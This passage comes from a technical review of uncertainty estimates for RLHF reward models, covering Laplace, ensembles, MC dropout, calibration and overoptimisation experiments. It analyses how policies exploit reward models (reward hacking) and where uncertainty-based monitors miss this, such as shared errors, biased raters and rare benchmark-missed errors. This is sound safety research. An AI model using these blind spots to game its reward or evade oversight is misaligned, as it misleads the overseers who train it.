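L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior probability of w is proportional to exp(−L(w)). Inserting the approximation gives a Gaussian distribution centred on w* with covariance H⁻¹. The score wᵀz is linear in w, so its variance is

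Var = zᵀ H⁻¹ z.

H follows from the loss for one comparison, −log sigmoid(wᵀΔ), where Δ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. Differentiating twice gives s(1 − s)ΔΔᵀ, where s is the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. Adding up the comparisons and the penalty gives

H = Σ s(1 − s) ΔΔᵀ + λI.

Each comparison reduces uncertainty about the weights along the direction in which its two responses differed. Comparisons that the model predicts are close to even contribute most, because s(1 − s) peaks at 0.25 when s is one half. In directions that no comparison tested, only λ limits the uncertainty.

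In the example, s is 0.73 and s(1 − s) is about 0.197. With λ = 1 and 254 comparisons, H has diagonal entries of 51 and off-diagonal entries of 50. Its precision, the inverse of the variance, is 101 along (1, 1) and 1 perpendicular to it. The ordinary response lies entirely along (1, 1), so its variance is 36/101, or about 0.36. The padded response lies half along that direction and half perpendicular to it, so its variance is 18/101 + 18/1, or about 18.2. Its score of 3.0 has a standard deviation of 4.3, so the correct value of 0 is within one standard deviation of the score.

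A short and excellent response with features (6, 0) also gets a variance of 18.2. The Laplace variance measures how uncertain a response's score is given the data, so someone still has to check whether the score is wrong.

The size of the warning also depends on an arbitrary choice, the value of λ. If λ were 10, the padded response's variance would be about 2.0 and the ordinary one's 0.33. Unlike the dropout rate, though, λ loses its influence in any direction that the comparisons cover. At the original λ, doubling the comparisons would halve the ordinary response's Laplace variance and leave the padded one's near 18.

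Cercola and colleagues restrict the method to the last layer because H has one entry for every pair of weights. Their head has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries, few enough to compute exactly. Scoring a new response then takes one matrix calculation and no further passes through the language model. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and omits the factor s(1 − s), making H easier to update as comparisons arrive. That factor is never more than 0.25, so omitting it overstates the information in the data at least fourfold, but the precision in untested directions is still λ.

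Using only the last layer limits the method, because it treats the features as fixed. If the language model maps a padded response and an ordinary one to nearly the same z, the method gives them nearly the same variance, whatever H contains.

### Ensembles and their starting weights

For K separately trained heads with scores r₁ to r_K and mean r̄, the ensemble's variance is the sample variance

Var = Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1).

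The heads train on the same comparisons, but random starting weights can keep them different. The gradient from one comparison is a multiple of Δ, so training moves the weights only in directions in which some pair of responses differed. The component of the starting weights orthogonal to all those directions doesn't change.

Suppose one head starts at (1.2, −0.4) and another at (−0.5, 0.9). Every difference in the example lies along (1, 1), so training adds the same amount to both weights of a head until they sum to 1. The heads finish at (1.3, −0.3) and (−0.2, 1.2). Both score the ordinary response at 4.24, but the first scores the padded response at −1.8 and the second scores it at 7.2.

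Weight decay towards zero removes this disagreement, because it shrinks the untested part of every head's weights to zero and all the heads finish at (0.5, 0.5). *RewardUQ* avoids this with a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. A Laplace approximation can safely use a penalty towards zero, because it treats the penalty as the only information available in untested directions.

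Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, each trained ensemble member can be an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. This holds if each member trains on labels with fresh random noise added, and a penalty of the right strength pulls it towards random weights drawn from the prior. The added noise supplies the uncertainty in directions that the data cover, and the random prior weights supply it elsewhere.

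The table gives the variances for the example. The ensemble rows assume many heads, starting weights with unit variance, λ = 1 and a quadratic approximation to the loss.

| Method | Ordinary (4.24, 4.24) | Padded (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, p = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.36 | 18.2 |
| Ensemble pulled towards random starts, same labels | 0.004 | 18.0 |
| Ensemble pulled towards random starts, noisy labels | 0.36 | 18.2 |
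| Ensemble pulled towards zero, same labels | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble pulled towards zero, noisy labels | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The last row is the most misleading because it makes the ensemble's score for the padded response look more certain than its score for the ordinary one. The heads differ only in how they fitted the noise, which affects only the direction that the data cover. The padded response lies partly outside that direction, so the heads' scores vary less for it.

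With only five heads, the measured standard deviation would typically be off by about 35%. That would rarely hide a gap as large as the one between 0.36 and 18.2.

Random starting weights may not be enough to make an ensemble disagree when its networks have hidden layers. Osband and colleagues trained small networks on eleven points, ten of them with the value zero. Ensemble members that differed only in their starting weights barely disagreed anywhere. Training each member on a different random sample of the points produced disagreement near the one non-zero value, but almost none on the far side, where every sample contained only zeros. They recommended either penalising each member for moving away from its starting weights or adding the output of a fixed, untrained random network to each member's output.

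### When dropout acts in deeper layers

The tie between the ordinary and padded responses depends on dropout acting on the inputs of a linear head. In a deeper layer, dropout changes the features themselves. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations of that layer, then for small disturbances the variance is roughly

Var ≈ p/(1 − p) × Σ (hᵢ ∂r/∂hᵢ)².

This formula replaces the fixed weight in the earlier one with the score's sensitivity to each unit, which can vary between responses. If the score is more sensitive to dropped units on a strange response, the spread will be larger, and MC dropout could separate the padded response from the ordinary one. But dropout training optimizes predictions on the training data and does not train the network to be more sensitive outside it.

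The formula implies that, for one kind of network, the variance gives no useful warning in gaps between clusters of data. This network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, with dropout on that layer. Its variance is p/(1 − p) times a sum of terms wᵢ²hᵢ². Each hᵢ² is a convex function of the input, so the sum is convex too. On a straight line between two familiar inputs, the variance therefore can never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends, however wide the gap. It can still grow as inputs move outwards past the data, as it did in the carbon dioxide test.

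Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found that the dropout spread grew little even in regions without training data. They trained networks with two hidden layers on a curve with a gap in the middle of the data and compared them with two standard Bayesian methods. The Bayesian methods' uncertainty grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout spread stayed nearly constant with 15, 50 or 150 training points. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 points, the network made large errors in a region without training data, but its spread was no larger there than elsewhere.

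Pooling predictions from networks with different random starts restored the rise in uncertainty where data were missing. The pooled spread was closer to the Bayesian spreads when Djupskås and colleagues trained the networks without dropout, which suggests that most of the useful information came from differences between separately trained networks. The networks had only 32 units per hidden layer in the one-dimensional tests and fitted smooth curves, so the result shows that a flat spread is possible, but a large reward model may not have one.

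The placement of dropout also affects how closely the spread follows the size of the score. Verdoja and Kyrki found this link especially visible when dropout came just before the last linear layer, and they note that non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken it. This is a reason to put dropout in the inner layers of a reward model whose scores rise during training.

### Errors that every score shares

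So far, the error on the padded response has come from a gap in the data, which a good method can detect. Other errors appear in every member of an ensemble.

Suppose J reward models score a response, and each score equals the true quality plus an error with variance s². Let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors, and suppose the developer has removed any constant offsets between the models. The mean score's error is the average of the J errors, and its variance is

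(1/J²) × [J s² + J(J − 1)ρs²] = s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Define disagreement as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The true quality cancels, which leaves the average squared error minus the square of the average error. Its expected value is

s² − s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J) = s²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

(Dividing by J − 1 instead of J, as the sample variance does, would give s²(1 − ρ).)

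When five models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the mean's error variance is 0.84s² and the expected disagreement is 0.16s². The disagreement reflects only the error variance that averaging removes, which is less than a fifth of the total. Even with an unlimited number of such models, the mean's error variance would fall only to 0.80s². If the five models' errors were independent, the mean's error variance would be 0.20s² and the expected disagreement would be 0.80s², so the more accurate ensemble would also disagree more.

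*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects these formulas to best-of-N sampling. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's mean score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln N) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. For 1,000 responses, this limit is 3.7s with one reward model, 3.4s with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 1.7s with five whose errors are independent.

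They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. The proof takes three steps:

1. Write each score as r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + e_j(x, y), where q is the true quality and e_j is the error of model j.
2. Choose any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses. Define a different quality q′ = q + h and different errors e_j′ = e_j − h.
3. Then q′ + e_j′ = q + e_j = r_j. Every score is the same in both cases, and so is every quantity that anyone can calculate from the scores, including their disagreement.

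If h is large for padded responses, either people value padding or every model overrates it, and the scores fit both explanations equally well. The Laplace variance can't distinguish them either, because the features and training comparisons it also uses stay the same when q changes to q′.

Under the theorem, disagreement within the ensemble can still indicate shared error indirectly if shared and individual errors grow together. Unfamiliar text might increase both, for example. Whether it does depends on the models and responses, and a developer can check this only with information from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or an exact checker.

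The outside measure can also have errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if its noise has variance τ² and is independent of the models' errors, it raises the estimated error variance of the ensemble's mean by τ² but does not change the disagreement. The noise therefore cannot be distinguished from an error that all the models share. Using two outside measures with independent errors removes the problem, because the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors equals the true error covariance. Two judges that both favour long answers would not meet this condition.

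Dropout passes share errors because they all use one set of trained weights. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) makes a similar point when explaining some strange dropout estimates. It says that dropout disturbs a single fitted network locally, whereas separately trained networks can fit the data in different ways. For a linear head, the average over all masks is exactly the score in evaluation mode. If that score's error has a variance of 4 across responses and the masks add a variance of 1, the errors of two passes have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging more passes reduces the variance from the masks but leaves the variance of 4. In the example, a thousand dropout passes on the padded response would average close to 3.0, although the response's true value is 0.

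Biased raters create a shared error that the Laplace method and ensembles with random starts also fail to detect. Suppose the developer adds 200 comparisons in which one response is one unit better and the other is one unit longer. The raters value length as much as quality, so they split evenly, as w = (0.5, 0.5) predicts. Each comparison has s(1 − s) = 0.25 and adds 0.5 to the precision perpendicular to (1, 1). Together they raise it from 1 to 101, which equals the precision along (1, 1). The padded response's Laplace variance falls from 18.2 to 0.36, the same as the ordinary response's. The heads of a random-start ensemble now agree on both responses' scores, and dropout still gives each response a variance of 1.0. If length has no real value, the padded response's score is still three points too high, which is now five Laplace standard deviations. More comparisons from the same raters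 would further reduce the Laplace and ensemble variances but not the three-point error.

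## Tests on fixed data: calibration and error detection

The formulas show which errors a method could flag. To test whether it flags them in practice, researchers score responses that people have already judged and check whether the uncertainty is higher where the score is wrong. These tests need no policy training, so researchers can repeat them across many models and settings.

### Calibration is not error detection

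A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what people choose. Among comparisons where it gives the left response a 70% chance of winning, the left response should win 70% of the time. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n predictions into bins by probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in bin b − average predicted probability in bin b|,

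where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. A model that is 95% sure of every choice but right on only 75% has an ECE of 0.20. Researchers often report the negative log-likelihood too, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). It penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong choice made with 99% confidence costs 4.6, and one made with 60% confidence costs 0.9.

A calibrated model may still be unable to flag its errors. If it is right on 75% of comparisons and always reports 75% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. An equally accurate model that reports 99.9% when it is right and 99% when it is wrong is poorly calibrated, but a threshold between those two values would catch every error.

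In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensembles gave well-calibrated probabilities for human choices but were weak at detecting errors. They trained the ensembles on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and received a new random scoring layer. For each member, each comparison had an equal chance of counting double or being left out.

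To test error detection, the researchers had to separate the ensemble's errors from label noise. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data and checked whether the members disagreed more on comparisons where the ensemble was further from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

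Disagreement among ensemble members did not help in choosing training data either. In a test of active learning, where the model's uncertainty decides which examples people label next, Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and kept the one with the most disagreement, until they had 4,096. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspect ensemble members are too alike when they all start from one pretrained model. They suggest pretraining several models, or building uncertainty into pretraining, for instance with dropout. Developers have since mostly pretrained without dropout.

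### Four methods on the same comparisons

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on reward models with common data and metrics:

| Method | Source of the spread | Language model underneath | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-head ensemble | 20 small networks that read the same features | Frozen | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of adapters, each with its own linear head | Adapted by each member | 4 billion |
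| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation over one linear head | Frozen | 32 billion |
| MC dropout | 20 random masks | Fine-tuned | 4 billion |

Each method returns a score r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The model counts as confident in a comparison if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. For example, if β = 2, the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, and both uncertainties are 0.2, the intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the model is confident. If both uncertainties are 0.3, the intervals overlap and the model is not confident.

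The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right. The confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong, the more dangerous case for an overseer. *RewardUQ* combines the two rates in a ranking score. With w for the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, it is

RS = confident-true rate / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − confident-false rate / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

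The constant 0.2 is a compromise. At 0, the score would not depend on the win rate, only on how often right and wrong predictions are confident. At 1, it would be the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate.

Accuracy has a large effect on the ranking score even at 0.2. A model with a win rate of 80%, a confident-true rate of 50% and a confident-false rate of 5% scores 0.46. If the same model had no uncertainty estimates, all its predictions would count as confident and it would score 0.40. A model with a win rate of 90% and no uncertainty estimates would score 0.62. A model can therefore rank high because its predictions are better, even if its uncertainty estimates are uninformative.

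*RewardUQ* also checks the intervals for calibration. The intervals imply a lower and an upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other, and the expected bound calibration error (EBCE) measures how far the observed frequency falls outside those bounds. EBCE doesn't penalize wide bounds, so a model whose bounds always ran from 0 to 1 would have an EBCE of zero.

The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000). The test set was RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The language models were general-purpose Qwen3 models and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

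The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the MLP-head ensemble scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and starting model mattered more than method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better on the Skywork models. On general-purpose Qwen3 models, they fell behind the LoRA ensemble and MC dropout, which train the language model and so depend less on its initial features. This fits the mathematics of the last layer, since a head's output cannot reflect a difference between responses that the features do not represent.

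Gains in ranking score shrank as models grew larger. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Calibration differed little between methods. According to *RewardUQ*'s project page, ECE stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04 in all configurations, although the MLP-head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

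The ranking of methods is less secure than the effect of the starting model, for two reasons. First, β was 2 for the MLP heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Changing β moves comparisons between confident and unconfident without changing which responses have the largest uncertainty, so part of any gap between methods may come from this choice. Second, *RewardUQ* tuned each method on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, which resemble one of the training sets. For the Bayesian head, the tuned penalty λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 across language models. In a direction that no training comparison tested, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√λ, so it differs tenfold across this range. The choice of λ therefore matters for unfamiliar outputs, but tuning on familiar comparisons provides little evidence about which value is right for them.

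### Dropout with an ordinary reward model

*RewardUQ*'s dropout results do not come from a reward model with a scoring head. They come from a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward for a response is a constant times

log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Here π is the trained policy and π₀ its starting point. With dropout just before the output layer, the reward adds up the effects of each mask over all tokens, so its spread could grow with the length of a response, whether or not the response is unfamiliar. The tuned dropout rate was 0.05 or 0.1 for every language model, and 0.1 was the highest rate tried. These results leave open how dropout would behave in an ordinary reward model.

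*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Pan and colleagues put a small scoring network on top of a LLaMA-3 reward model and trained it to predict ratings directly. They ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty estimates and measured the prediction error on the less uncertain half. For comparison, they measured the error of a model without uncertainty estimates on randomly chosen halves. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) and R², the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain.

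| Test set | Measure | Random half | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | MSE | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 |
| | R² | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | MSE | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 |
| | R² | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | MSE | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 |
| | R² | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.881 |

Dropout did better than random selection on every measure. By MSE, it was roughly equal to the ensemble on HelpSteer, clearly worse on UltraFeedback and better on PKU-SafeRLHF. By R², it was worse than the ensemble on all three datasets.

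The two measures differ because R² accounts for the variance of the selected ratings. Since R² = 1 − MSE/variance, that variance is MSE/(1 − R²). On HelpSteer, it is 0.95 for a random half and 0.69 for the half that dropout selected, which is 27% lower. The MSE fell by 28%, so almost all of dropout's improvement came from selecting responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. This also explains most of dropout's improvement on the other two datasets and most of the ensemble's on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

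One possible reason is that the spread of outputs under dropout tends to grow with their size, as Verdoja and Kyrki showed for simple networks, so outputs near zero look certain. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless responses presumably have low severity ratings, so a detector that treated small outputs as certain would select many harmless responses and look accurate.

Pan and colleagues' own method, which predicts several quantiles of the rating, did best on all three datasets. This is partly because they measured error as the gap between a prediction and a rating, which includes noise in the rating. A method that learns where ratings scatter can therefore do well without finding the reward model's own mistakes. Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by using artificial labels, which let them compare predictions with known probabilities instead of single noisy labels.

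### Question answering with fine-tuned language models

Classification studies compare dropout with last-layer Laplace more directly. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with LoRA to answer multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. For MC dropout, they trained the adapters at a dropout rate of 0.1 and averaged the probabilities over ten passes. They compared MC dropout with an ensemble of three fine-tuned models and with two Laplace approximations, one for the adapter weights in the output layer and one for all adapter weights.

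The table shows ECE in percentage points. The last two columns test the OpenBookQA models on unfamiliar subjects.

| Method | Winogrande (small) | OpenBookQA | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 | 16.1 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| MC dropout | 29.4 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 24.7 | 13.3 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Laplace, output layer | 22.8 | 15.8 | 30.3 | 33.6 |
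| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1 | 6.4 | 15.8 | 24.7 |

MC dropout barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Last-layer Laplace helped on some datasets and hardly at all on others, while Laplace over all the adapters helped a great deal. Accuracy was similar across the methods, so they differed mainly in confidence.

These figures describe the averaged predictions, so they don't measure whether the ten passes disagreed more on wrong answers, but they suggest that the disagreement was small. For a choice between two options, averaging over passes divides the difference in scores by roughly √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that difference across passes. If v is 1, averaging lowers a 98% prediction only to 96%. Lowering it to 70% would take a standard deviation of about 7.2 points in the score difference. On the small Winogrande set, the ordinary model was right 67% of the time with an average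 confidence near 99%, so dropout would have needed a very large spread to fix its calibration, though even a small spread could be useful for ranking responses.

Temperature scaling also shows that a large drop in ECE need not mean better error detection. The method divides all the model's scores by one number, chosen on held-out data. When each question has two answer options, this can never change which of two predictions is more confident. But when Yang and colleagues set aside data for tuning, it cut ECE on the small Winogrande set from 30.8 to 12.8. MC dropout cut it only to 29.5, last-layer Laplace to 11.6 and Laplace over all the adapters to 7.8. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of all. A reward model could likewise become much better calibrated through one number that contains no information about any particular response.

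Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* with newer models, including Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and versions that read images. Temperature scaling was again competitive with recent Bayesian methods. They argue that several of the standard datasets are poor tests of fine-tuning because the base model already knows most of the answers. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

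They also trained on increasingly large versions of Winogrande. Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on the small versions, but all the methods converged as the data grew. Yang and colleagues also focused on datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples. Even the smallest training set in *RewardUQ* is six times that size, so the gains in these classification tests may not carry over to reward models on familiar text.

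MC dropout did better in Samplawski and colleagues' active learning test, where a model had to match a plotted curve to its equation. Training began with ten examples, and each round added the ten on which the passes disagreed most. Dropout performed about as well as BLoB, which learns a variance for many of the adapter weights. Most methods that use repeated passes or several models had a better negative log-likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that disagreement between dropout passes can be informative when data are scarce. However, these methods also average their predictions at test time, which can improve the likelihood by itself, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing better examples.

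*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also compares its method with MC dropout on unfamiliar subjects. Its method has an ECE of 11.1 on computer science questions, against 33.7 for dropout. But its dropout figures on the unfamiliar subjects exactly match those of Yang and colleagues, so they should not count as a second measurement.

In Samplawski and colleagues' tests, dropout needed no more memory than a single model but was much slower, because it ran the entire network ten times. A Laplace approximation over all the adapters needed far more memory as models grew. A Laplace approximation for a single scoring head avoids both the slowdown and the extra memory.

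### Unfamiliar inputs

Changing the subject or language gives a rough idea of how the methods respond to unfamiliar outputs. Sun and colleagues also compared chat with mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese using an ensemble of five reward models, and the ensemble's spread was about the same for chat as for the others.

This apparently serious failure may have a simpler explanation. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the five scores, which constant offsets between the models can inflate. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 3, and the real disagreement is 0.3 on chat and 0.9 on Japanese. The total would be √(9 + 0.09) = 3.01 on chat and √(9 + 0.81) = 3.13 on Japanese, so a threefold rise in real disagreement would raise the measured value by only 4%. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a penalty that keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

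*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) checked for offsets in an ensemble of scoring heads on a Gemma language model with two billion parameters. The heads disagreed substantially across benchmark datasets even though they shared a language model and training data. This disagreement may or may not correlate with their errors.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that unfamiliar responses reduced a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. Calibration was worst on responses slightly outside the training data, better on familiar responses and best on responses far outside the training data. A policy that drifts gradually from its starting point would pass through the region where calibration is worst. Unfamiliar responses were easier to detect than unfamiliar prompts, which helps an overseer because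 a policy changes only the responses.

The clearest evidence that dropout itself fails to respond to unfamiliar inputs is still the curve-fitting study by Djupskås and colleagues. With a dropout rate of 0.15, the spread stayed flat across gaps in the data for each of four random seeds. When they made the training labels noisier, the dropout spread widened across the whole range, including where data were plentiful, while a Bayesian neural network's spread stayed about the same where it had data. In this setting, then, dropout reacted to noise in the labels but not to missing data, the reverse of what a detector of exploitation needs. They call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method.

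Samplawski and colleagues tested a larger model by adding noise to medical images. At the highest noise level, an ordinary fine-tuned model stayed confident in its wrong answers. They name four Bayesian methods, including Laplace but not MC dropout, that became much less confident. Temperature scaling was also competitive here, so lower confidence overall could explain much of the difference.

### Errors that a benchmark does not contain

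All these studies measured uncertainty on existing responses, and no policy had searched for responses that the reward model being tested overrates. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from everything else that affects a training run. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it also excludes the responses that matter most for exploitation.

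Two reward models with the same benchmark results could differ greatly in how easily a policy can exploit them, because a benchmark can miss rare errors. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad but gets a very high score with low uncertainty. A benchmark of 3,000 responses has a 74% chance of containing none of these, and a single one would hardly change an average such as ECE or the confident-false rate. Best-of-N sampling with 60,000 draws would produce about six and probably select one. Reinforcement learning could make such responses common.

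The tests could also underrate a method. Disagreement between Bukharin and colleagues' two reward models correlated with quality on adversarial responses but hardly at all on ordinary ones. Gleave and Irving found weak correlations on ordinary summaries, which does not rule out a stronger signal on summaries that exploit the reward model.

A researcher could make a fixed test more relevant by saving responses from several stages of an earlier training run and having people judge them. The test set would then contain real exploitation, and every method could score the same responses. But those responses would exploit the reward model used in that run. If a developer subtracted a new uncertainty measure from the reward, training would favour high-scoring errors that the measure misses, and the saved responses might include none of those errors.

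## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Testing whether an uncertainty estimate still works under optimisation requires optimising a policy against the same reward model. Most researchers who have done this used ensembles. Their results bear on two questions: whether subtracting the members' disagreement from the reward produces a better policy, and whether disagreement is higher on outputs that exploit the reward model. An overseer who wants a warning needs disagreement to be higher on those outputs. A better policy does not show that it is, because the penalty could improve the policy without identifying any of them, for instance by slowing the policy's drift away from familiar text.

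### The gold-reward design

Many of these experiments follow Gao and colleagues' design. Researchers optimise a policy against a small reward model, the proxy, and track the policy's reward from a larger "gold" model, which labelled the proxy's training data.

The gold model in the original experiment had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

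best-of-N sampling: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where all the gains from optimisation are lost. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a reward model.

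The design favours ensembles in one way, because the gold model provides the labels and they therefore contain no systematic bias relative to the gold reward. The proxy's errors come from limited data and limited size, and separately trained models may make different errors of this kind. If human raters provided the labels and all overvalued length, every member of the ensemble would learn the same error.

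The KL penalty also complicates the comparison. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. A disagreement penalty that only slowed the policy would also look helpful at the end of a fixed-length run.

### Three ways to combine the scores

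Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this design to compare three ways of turning the scores R₁ to R_k of k reward models into one reward:

- The mean score is (1/k) Σ Rᵢ.
- The worst-case score is the lowest Rᵢ.
- The variance-penalised score is the mean minus λ × (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)², where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models score a response 2, 2 and −1. The mean is 1, the worst case is −1 and the variance is 2. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean gives a variance-penalised score of 0. If only the first two models overrate the response, the mean still rewards the policy for it, while the worst-case score discourages it.

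Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three scores from one formula. They treat the members' scores as a distribution p over possible rewards and imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards the low ones. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and p, so a small β makes large shifts cheap. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β) and rescale. The expected reward after the shift, plus the adversary's cost, is then

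effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

For the scores 2, 2 and −1 with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of −1 from 33% to 91%. The expected reward falls to −0.73, and adding the penalty of 0.73 gives an effective reward of 0.00.

As β grows, shifting probability becomes too expensive and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst case. In between, the first two terms of a series expansion are mean − variance/(2β), which is the variance-penalised score with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the rewards are normally distributed and approximate otherwise:

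| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −9.00 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | No lower limit |

For β below 0.5, the variance-penalised score is lower than all three reward models' scores. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. But a KL coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in many runs, would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value they found best for best-of-N sampling. The response in the example would score −99. The derivation also allows a separate β for reward uncertainty, which seems necessary when the KL coefficient is this small.

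The variance is also only a rough estimate with so few members. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 instead of k, which alone raises the variance in the example from 2 to 3.

The formula does not establish that uncertainty should lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment without an adversary reverses the signs and gives β log(average of e^(r/β)), which is 1.62 in the example and would encourage uncertain responses. The argument for a penalty is that optimisation acts somewhat like an adversary because it favours responses whose rewards are overestimated. No version of the formula helps when all the reward models make the same error. If all three score a bad response 2, the effective reward is 2 for every β.

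### What the penalty added in Coste and colleagues' experiments

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and trained on the same 46,000 prompts. They differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

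In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three ensemble scores beat single reward models of 44 million parameters. The final gold reward was about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually declined when responses were selected by the mean score, but not when they were selected by either of the other two.

The ensembles were less effective with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalised scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

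Win rates separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the final policy had a higher gold reward than policies optimised against single ensemble members. All runs used noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean score | Variance-penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-N | 57.7 | 61.3 |
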